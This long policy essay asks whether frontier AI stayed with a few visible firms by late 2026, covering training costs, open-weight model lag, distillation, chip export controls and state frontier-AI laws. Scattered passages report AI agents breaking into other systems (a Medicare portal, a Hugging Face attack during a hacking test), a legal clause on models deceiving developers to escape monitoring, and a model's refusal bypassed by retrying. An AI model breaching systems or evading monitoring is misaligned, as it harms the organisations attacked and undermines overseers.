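The sceptics are more convincing about promises that would make one company fall behind alone. OpenAI stopped repeating its promise to step aside, and Anthropic made its pause depend on being ahead. The defenders are right about less demanding measures, such as evaluators and shared information, which companies did adopt, though on narrower terms than they first announced. Askell and colleagues would have expected this pattern, since a company that admits evaluators loses much less ground if its rivals refuse to. A joint limit on progress would test both views properly, because it would be demanding but would bind every company at once. By early December 2026, the companies had not announced one.

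Such a limit would also have to work even if some developers stayed outside it. Amodei wanted restrictions on chip exports so that a slowdown would not let China take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats this risk as smaller, estimating that Chinese laboratories were six or seven months behind but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If so, an American slowdown would slow Chinese laboratories too. Limits on compute would reduce the American lead. Delaying releases might preserve it, but delays alone would let companies keep building more capable models in private.

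## Whether frontier AI has stayed with a few visible firms

A limit that only the leading companies accept would soon lose its value if many others could build the same systems, or if outsiders could not tell what anyone was building. Neither problem arises if frontier AI stays with a few visible firms. In late 2026 the leading builders were still few, but anyone could download models only some months behind theirs. Outsiders could see the leaders' buildings much better than the work inside them.

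### Four companies and a cut-off

People don't agree on where the frontier ends, so any count of frontier developers depends on a cut-off. One way to set it is by test scores, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into a single number. In the scores Epoch AI published with a May 2026 analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had 159, and Google, Anthropic and Meta also had models within five points of it. GPT-5.5 scored eight points higher than GPT-5 and came eight and a half months later, so five points is roughly five months of progress. A cut-off of eight points would add Moonshot, a Beijing company that publishes its models' weights.

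The count was similar half a year later on a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points. OpenAI, Google and Meta also ranked above the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had 47. If the frontier is drawn just above Kimi, it includes at least four companies. Three of them descend from laboratories on Karnofsky's 2016 list, and the fourth is Anthropic.

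These counts cover only models that outsiders can test, and they don't show who owns the computers. Anthropic and OpenAI rely heavily on other companies' data centres, so a full list of the firms that matter would include Amazon and Microsoft, which rent data centre capacity to them.

### The price of staying at the front

The hardware for the largest training runs cost single-digit millions of dollars in 2018 and costs more now. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. They counted energy and the share of the hardware's life that a run uses up. On that trend, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

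The largest AI data centres cost far more than a single training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts their construction cost at tens of billions of dollars. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record was equivalent to 80,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips that month and 300,000 by June 2025. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle, which Amazon and Anthropic use, as the largest tracked site in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 followed with 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Abilene site with 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

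A doubling every seven months is growth of about 3.3 times a year. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, at about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The comparison is loose because the first figure describes a single site and the second describes industry sales, but it suggests that the biggest sites are growing faster than the rest.

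Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta pay for much of this. Fitzgerald (2026) found in *Follow the CAPEX* that their combined capital spending exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expected to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion for the whole year. Amazon planned $220 billion of that, although its total includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing as well as AI.

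Spending on this scale may not last. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing Financial Times figures, reported that in that quarter Google, Meta and Amazon together spent about $45 billion more than they took in. A year earlier they had a combined surplus of $36.4 billion. If investors force them to cut back, the cost of keeping up will rise more slowly and companies just behind the frontier may catch up, but if investors keep funding them, fewer competitors will be able to follow. SpaceX, for example, planned to invest $278 billion in 2027.

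The leading developers also do not own most of the world's AI hardware, and Epoch AI concluded in a May 2026 newsletter that they did not yet use most AI compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the power capacity of all AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, while the three largest sites in November had a combined capacity of 2.8 gigawatts. A newcomer with enough money could therefore still get access to AI hardware.

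Heavy spending seems to put a firm near the front, but having the most compute does not guarantee the best model. Epoch roughly estimates that training took 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, which came out a month later. GPT-5 used about an eighth as much compute and scored slightly higher, 150 against 147. Epoch labels both compute estimates speculative, but an error would have to be very large to reverse the comparison.

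Frontier AI has largely stayed with a few firms. Costs rose as strategists had extrapolated in 2018, and at least four companies now produce the best public models, with a handful of firms renting out the computing power. A simple extrapolation of costs might have suggested that only one or two companies would remain at the frontier.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

The best-known challenge to the view that frontier AI has stayed with a few visible firms came from DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, and published the weights. Newspapers reported that R1 had cost less than $6 million. Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, partly because investors wondered whether AI needed so many chips.

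The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the earlier model on which it built R1. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. The training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that this sum excluded earlier research and trial runs. The figure also leaves out salaries, the purchase of the chips, and the further training that turned V3 into R1.

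The number is therefore a fair estimate of what it would cost someone who already knew exactly what to do to repeat the final run. It leaves out the cost of working out what to do, so it doesn't follow that a group with $6 million could have built V3.

V3 was still an achievement. Epoch estimates that training it took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a sixth of the 2.1 × 10^25 for the original GPT-4, and it scored seven points higher. But it came out 21 months later, when everyone needed less compute to reach GPT-4's level.

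### Why the same ability gets cheaper

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, through better network designs, cleaner data and improved training methods. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match the image classifier AlexNet had halved every 16 months. For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a halving every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024).

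Suppose the best model of some year costs $100 million to train. The table shows what it would cost to train an equally good model later at each of these rates, ignoring any fall in chip prices, and what the newest frontier model would cost if frontier training costs keep growing by a factor of 2.4 a year.

| Years later | Newest frontier model | Same ability, halving every 16 months | Same ability, halving every 8 months |
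|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $240 million | $59 million | $35 million |
| 2 | $576 million | $35 million | $12.5 million |
| 3 | $1,382 million | $21 million | $4.4 million |

A group with $20 million could afford the original ability after about three years at the slow rate, or a year and a half at the fast one. By then the leaders would have more capable systems, because they use the same improvements and also spend more. The price of old abilities can therefore fall while the price of new ones rises.

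DeepSeek-V3 closely fits the faster rate, at which the compute required halves every eight months. Over the 21 months between GPT-4 and V3, that is about a sixfold reduction, roughly the difference in compute between the two models. V3 also scored higher than GPT-4, so DeepSeek did somewhat better than the trend. But most of what looked like a break with the economics of AI in January 2025 was the usual decline in the compute needed to match an older model.

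Later open models are harder to explain this way. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch estimates that it took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eleventh of GPT-5's total. Six months of progress at the faster rate would reduce the requirement by a factor of 1.7, leaving a factor of nearly seven unexplained. Moonshot's methods may have been unusually good, or Epoch's guess about GPT-5 may be too high. Moonshot may also have prepared its model for the tests or learned from its competitors' models.

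### Measuring the lag

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones in months, by finding when the best closed models had about the same score as a given open model. Epoch did this for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average lag of four months. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. When Epoch instead required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the average lag was six months.

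The UK government's AI Security Institute tested models' hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It gave them 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and had them try to attack simulated computer networks. One network attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Two other sources are more recent. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the institute's later findings, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag in days on another index from Artificial Analysis.

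| Source | What it measured | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | Best available each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking skills, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, also from Z.AI | 6 to 7 months |
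| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model | 177 days |

Part of the variation comes from timing, because the lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later. Timing also helps explain why PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported in November that the gap was narrowing, while Tom's Hardware found a few weeks later that it was widening.

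There are better reasons to think the lag is longer than the general indexes suggest. Epoch itself warns that open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, estimated that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also noted that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside services that can make them perform worse. Artificial Analysis recently rebuilt its main index so that developers cannot train on most of the questions, and the Chinese models did slightly worse on some of the tests it added.

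Open models' lag on hacking had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured through most of 2025. But in April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI's result does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps as quickly. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was more reserved than AISI about GLM-5.2. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

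A lag in test scores may also differ from a lag in usefulness. By Raschka's count, DeepSeek-R1 was only 130 days behind at its launch, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argued in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody had used it for economically valuable work. They thought GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, both released in the summer of 2026, could do many of the coding tasks that had been so lucrative for Anthropic. If they are right, open models became a serious commercial alternative about a year and a half after R1's launch, which is the moment most people remember.

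### Who can build and who can use

The best open models come from sizeable companies. The Chinese developers include Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi as well as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI. Those elsewhere include Amazon in the United States and Mistral in France, which published the weights of its Large 4 in the same week as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Counting the companies at the front, perhaps a dozen organisations can train a model that is at most about six months behind the best. That is too many for an informal understanding among them, though it is still possible to list them all.

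Publishing a model's weights affects who can use a model much more than who can build one. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model, modify it and pass it on, and the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. AISI found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused a hacking task, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times.

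Models that trail the frontier can still do damage. When Firefox's programmers fix a security flaw, they publish the corrected code before users receive the update. In an October 2026 Epoch study, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A rule that covered only the four leading companies would not have affected those attacks.

Models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card take longer to catch up, but Epoch estimated in August 2025 that they reach the frontier's level within a year. A few firms therefore no longer control who can use abilities that are several months old, though they still do most of the building. Anyone who wants to keep a dangerous ability from the public has to act in the months before an open model acquires it.

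### Learning from the leaders' answers

The followers may be keeping up partly by distilling the leaders' models. In distillation, a developer sends large numbers of questions to a more capable model and trains its own model on the answers. This is cheaper than discovering how to produce good answers independently, and the developer doesn't need the other model's weights. A company can therefore stay close behind the frontier without being able to advance it.

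The evidence that distillation matters comes mostly from interested parties and unnamed sources. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. Moonshot had denied that distillation made Kimi K3 so good, and credited changes to the model's design. People who spoke to Reuters said that better safeguards against distillation had since slowed both Moonshot and Z.AI, and that Moonshot had begun to learn from Google's and Meta's models instead.

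Hardware was also holding the followers back. On 19 November 2026 an American rule began to require licences for Chinese companies to use computing power in data centres abroad above the equivalent of about 750 H100 chips. DeepSeek had trained V3 on nearly three times that many chips two years earlier, so a competitive open model takes far more hardware than the rule allows without a licence, even if it takes far less than the leaders have. Moonshot, which rents most of its computing power and prefers providers abroad, expected the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it lost access to those providers completely.

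Tom's Hardware reported an estimate that the two pressures together could leave Chinese models nine months behind. Because the pressures began within weeks of each other, a longer lag in 2027 would not reveal which one caused it. Either way, it would show that Chinese models had stayed close in 2026 because of access to American chips or models. That would fit ChinaTalk's earlier estimate that Chinese laboratories would be about twice as far behind without American models and methods.

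Predictions that China is about to catch up with the US in AI have been wrong before. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, observed that evaluations had consistently put Chinese models behind American ones over the past year, while people kept describing China as catching up or possibly winning. She attributed this perception partly to the lasting shock of DeepSeek's release. A follower that is always four months behind is keeping pace with a moving frontier but not closing the gap.

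### Compute for running models

Using a model on a large scale also takes a lot of computing power, even for someone who has its weights. Many current models do better when they process more text before answering, and an agent working on a long task may process tens of millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Companies therefore need a growing share of their hardware to run models. In May 2026, Epoch found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power to produce them.

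In AISI's tests, one attempt at a simulated network attack used up to 100 million tokens. At advertised prices, that cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A criminal can afford a few attempts with any of them. A million attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost $46 million, which few organisations could spend. With V4-Pro they would cost $1.2 million, but the attacks would be less capable.

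Running AI models takes chips, which partly restores the advantage of large organisations after the weights have become public. A company with a gigawatt of capacity can run far more agents at once than somebody with a rented server. But the need for chips also weakens any measure of AI that counts only training operations, because two companies with identical models can have very different abilities if one has a hundred times as many chips to run them on.

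### Seeing the building and missing the model

Large data centres are hard to hide, as advocates of governance through compute expected. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the institute finds them through news, company announcements, social media and satellite images. Its staff then use the images, building permits and company documents to estimate each site's power, computing capacity and cost. A small research institute can now publish figures that might once have required an intelligence agency. The method works best on companies that announce their plans, and might miss a site whose owner took care to disguise it.

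The size of a site sets only a very loose upper limit on what somebody could train there. The record site of June 2025 had the equivalent of 300,000 H100 chips. Each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, so if a third of that is useful work, the site performs 10^20 a second, or about 7.8 × 10^26 in 90 days. On Epoch's estimates, that is enough to train Grok 4 one and a half times or GPT-5 nearly twelve times. The site would perform the same number of operations if it spent those 90 days only answering customers' questions at the same rate of use, and the two uses would look alike from above.

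A satellite picture does not show who is using the machines either. Epoch lists Colossus 1 as owned by SpaceXAI and used by Anthropic, a competitor, and an outsider can learn this because somebody disclosed it.

Outsiders can calculate the training compute of open models. DeepSeek reported that V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the total is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which matches Epoch's figure. For closed models, outsiders usually know neither the parameter count nor the token count. Epoch's table lists no training compute for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from 2026, and only speculative estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4, from 2025. Training compute is less visible than it was in 2018, when OpenAI could calculate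 the compute behind other laboratories' best results from their published papers.

Finding an unknown developer is harder still. To identify models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI went through the releases of seven companies known to have enough hardware. It then searched public leaderboards for any other model that scored as high as the weaker models in that class. This should catch a developer who wants attention, but a government or company that trained a large model in secret would not appear on a leaderboard.

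The leading companies have models that nobody outside can test. Epoch notes that they do not always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, business or competition, and its table lists a Google DeepMind mathematics system as unreleased. Unreleased models can still affect the world by writing the company's code or helping to train their successors. Models that are released may come out months after training ends. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023.

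Every published lag therefore starts too late for anyone who wants to know what is possible, because it counts from a model's release. If a company uses a model privately for three months before releasing it, and an open model matches it four months after the release, the open developers are seven months behind. During those first three months, only the company's staff and any evaluators it has admitted know what the model can do.

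News of accidents has been slow as well. In June 2026, an AI system gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September. That month, Google confirmed that one of its tests had led to a breach in May. These delays do not prove concealment, because a company may need weeks to notice an incident and work out what happened. But by the shorter estimates, an open model can catch up with the frontier in about the same three or four months. In July, an analyst could have used satellite pictures to measure the largest data centres to within a reasonable margin without learning of either breach.

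## Whether a small number of firms proved easier to govern

Outsiders can name the leading AI companies and photograph their data centres, but governing these companies means getting them to do things they otherwise would not. Since 2023 the United States, the European Union and three American states have tried to do this, and all used training compute to decide who their rules cover.

### Compute as a legal trigger

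President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came first, requiring companies to tell the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, how they protected it and how it performed in safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it covers more models, as the law firm Crowell & Moring points out in its comparison, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

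California's SB 53 became the model for New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three reserve their heaviest duties for "large frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

| Rule | Compute line | Main duties | Maximum fine | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order (2023) | 10^26 | Report training, security and test results | None of its own | Revoked January 2025 |
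| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar, with 72 hours to report incidents | $1 million, then $3 million | From January 2027 |
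| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Similar to New York, plus a yearly outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million | From January 2027, audits from 2028 |

Very few developers meet these tests. In July 2026 Crowell & Moring wrote that "only a handful of models" exceeded 10^26 FLOP, so at most a handful of companies developed them. Illinois should soon provide an official count. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to register with the state's emergency management agency from January 2027 and share the cost of administering the law. The agency must publish a list of those that have filed.

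New York's law took longer to settle. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and an amended version the following March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original covered only models whose training compute cost more than $100 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reported that the final version adopted California's definition instead. New York also set up an office to evaluate large developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* places this office in the state's financial regulator.

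### What the companies must do

Under SB 53, a large developer has to publish and follow a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks, secures unreleased models and decides whether to release them. It also has to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using its own models internally, including unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test. The law, as recorded in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

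California's duty to report incidents is narrow. Developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and clearly makes a catastrophe more likely. The July attack on Hugging Face, the best-known AI accident of the year, injured nobody and happened during a test of the agents' hacking skills. The law may therefore not have required OpenAI to report it, though lawyers could dispute whether the deception clause applied.

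The American fines are also small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion up to $1 million for a violation, or 0.005% of its revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $600 million. The European Commission has had this power over general-purpose models only since August 2026, so there has been little time to see how it is used. California and Illinois also reserve their fines for large developers. A start-up with an enormous training run but little revenue has to publish a basic report on its model, but neither state can fine it for failing to.

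Illinois demands the most of large developers. Each must hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor the unredacted documents and publish the auditor's report with limited redactions. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. Advocates had wanted audits in California and New York too, but both states dropped the provision, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

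### Why narrow laws could pass

There is a good case that these laws passed because they applied to only a few rich companies. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A law that applies to five companies gives thousands of others little reason to fight it, and the five can afford lawyers and safety staff. According to SB 53, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law mostly made an existing practice mandatory. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, as the Daily Herald reported, and the state's House passed it unanimously.

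Colorado's experience with a broader law fits this account. Its 2024 AI Act covered many businesses that use AI to make important decisions about people. Elon Musk's xAI and the federal Justice Department both sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, thought the replacement dropped many important safety and testing requirements. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the dispute.

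But a bill that covers only a few firms can still fail. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that also covered only very large models but would have required developers to be able to shut them down. Utah's HB 286 used the same compute and revenue tests as SB 53. It passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Connecticut enacted a broad AI law despite the industry's objections. Covering few firms seems to help most when a law mainly requires disclosure and those firms do not object.

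### Control of the chip supply

The chip industry is even more concentrated than AI development. Besides Nvidia and TSMC, it depends on one Dutch company, ASML, which builds the machines that print the finest circuits. In October 2022 the US government used this bottleneck to restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. In 2018 Hwang had expected governments to do something like this.

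The restrictions reduced what Chinese developers could buy but left gaps. Nvidia designed the H800 to stay within the first limits, and DeepSeek trained V3 on it, although a second rule banned the chip's sale to China in October 2023. Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad until November 2026, when the Commerce Department issued a rule limiting this. Smuggling was another way around the restrictions. That same month, the department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer that faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

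The government has also changed its mind about how strict to be. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. An H200 does about as many operations a second as an H100, so if all of those chips were H200s, they would have nearly three times the computing capacity of the record data centre of June 2025. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

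The effect of the controls is hard to measure. Chinese models have stayed some months behind American ones, but nobody knows how far behind they would have been with unlimited chips. The clearest evidence comes from Chinese developers such as Moonshot, which expected much slower releases if it lost access to chips abroad. The controls show that a government can use a concentrated supply chain to slow foreign competitors. They have not made American developers more careful, because no comparable rule makes a domestic company's access to chips depend on its safety practices.

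Concentration also gives the government a reason to protect the supplier. When Huang resigned during a scandal in November 2026, Trump lobbied Nvidia's board directly, and it reinstated him 11 days later. Lau and colleagues also cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Congress may now tighten the rules. Leaders of both parties in the House support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or letting Chinese companies use them remotely.

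### Attempts to override the states

The opposing case is that the features that make these companies easy to find also make them powerful. They have money to spend on politics, they employ many of the people who understand the technology, and officials see them as important to national strength. SB 53 makes exceptions for federal interests. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activities.

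Technology companies and their allies in Washington have tried several times to replace state AI laws with a single, lighter federal standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) traces the attempts. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules already override conflicting state AI laws. EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel a state law.

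Congress could preempt state AI laws by statute. In June 2026 Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described one plan, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against such a freeze. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would instead make the federal law a minimum and let stricter state laws stand. Obernolte had not yet agreed to her changes.

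The industry has a reasonable argument for one standard. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association said at a debate on 1 December that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is more convincing for consumer laws than for frontier laws, which exempt small businesses and are already very similar. OpenAI wrote a voluntary framework to fit all three states' requirements, so the differences between state laws look manageable, at least for frontier developers.

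### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on both sides of the regulation debate in the midterm elections of November 2026. Leading the Future, a political funding network that wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million. Its backers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which wants stricter rules and has received money from Anthropic and Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million. These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

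At least 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but Leading the Future backed many people in safe seats. Its best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary in New York. It spent $8 million on that race, more than twice the largest fine the act allows for a repeat offence. Public First spent $15 million supporting Bores, so money alone does not explain the result.

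Campaign spending did little to sway voters in the general election. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and several of them had campaigned against data centres and the technology industry. Musk spent more than $445 million in all, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* concluded that most of the biggest spenders gained little. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) found that both AI networks had largely stopped supporting candidates directly by the general election.

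The elections therefore count against the idea that a few rich companies can always get the politicians they want. They are weaker evidence that the companies have lost influence over the details of regulation. In New York's primary, people tied to competing AI laboratories funded both sides of an argument about how to regulate the laboratories. A legislator who wants strict rules may still depend on one company's founders for campaign money and on several companies' staff for technical advice.

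### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, with Brockman for OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists what a company should have under it:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems;
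- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Six signatures covered most of America's frontier developers and their main chip supplier. Such an agreement would have been much harder to reach with hundreds of companies. But NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) pointed out that the accord sets no penalties and does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standard they apply. Illinois's law settles part of this by regulating conflicts of interest and requiring publication. The signatories instead agreed to meet regularly and develop the standards themselves. Some important companies also stayed out. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported that Microsoft's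 chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign.

The companies were few enough to meet around a table, and Trump asked them to regulate themselves. He called the accord "morally binding" and praised their "self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a solution, while Amodei called it only "a start". According to the text, it may later make sense to turn the commitments into law. The accord has already had some effect, since OpenAI presented its November agreements with outside assessors as a way of fulfilling it. Still, it was the federal government's main response to a summer in which AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

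### Models below the line

Compute thresholds have a technical weakness because they measure the computing power used to train a model rather than the capabilities that make it dangerous. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

Epoch AI's estimates for 2025, though speculative, suggest he had a point. By those estimates, a law like SB 53 would require a report on Grok 4 but not on GPT-5, which scored slightly higher. Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5, fell below even the lower European threshold.

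The problem gets worse as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP in September 2025, when California enacted SB 53, will take about 10^25 by the end of 2027. More companies will also be able to afford training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Crowell & Moring cites projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold can therefore miss dangerous models while covering a growing number that are no longer at the frontier.

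Lawmakers can respond by updating the definition. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change it. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. Outsiders usually cannot check at present, because SB 53 does not require developers to publish how much compute they used. The EU has more room to act, since the Commission can change the EU's threshold and also designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk because of the model's abilities.

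Another answer is to regulate companies instead of models. A law might cover every developer that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI research, and apply to all of its work, however little compute each model used. This suits a field where a few companies build most of the models. It would also cover internal use and the security of the company's research, which per-model thresholds handle badly. The revenue test in the state laws partly takes this approach, but it applies only after a company has trained a model above the compute threshold.

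Rules for companies would still miss a small group that fine-tunes a capable open-weight model for hacking. Research spending would be a better test than revenue, because investors can fund a laboratory for years before it sells anything. Another option is to regulate a particular activity. According to Politico, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. A company could do that work for months without releasing anything, so a regulator would have to rely on auditors with access to the company or on employees willing to report it.
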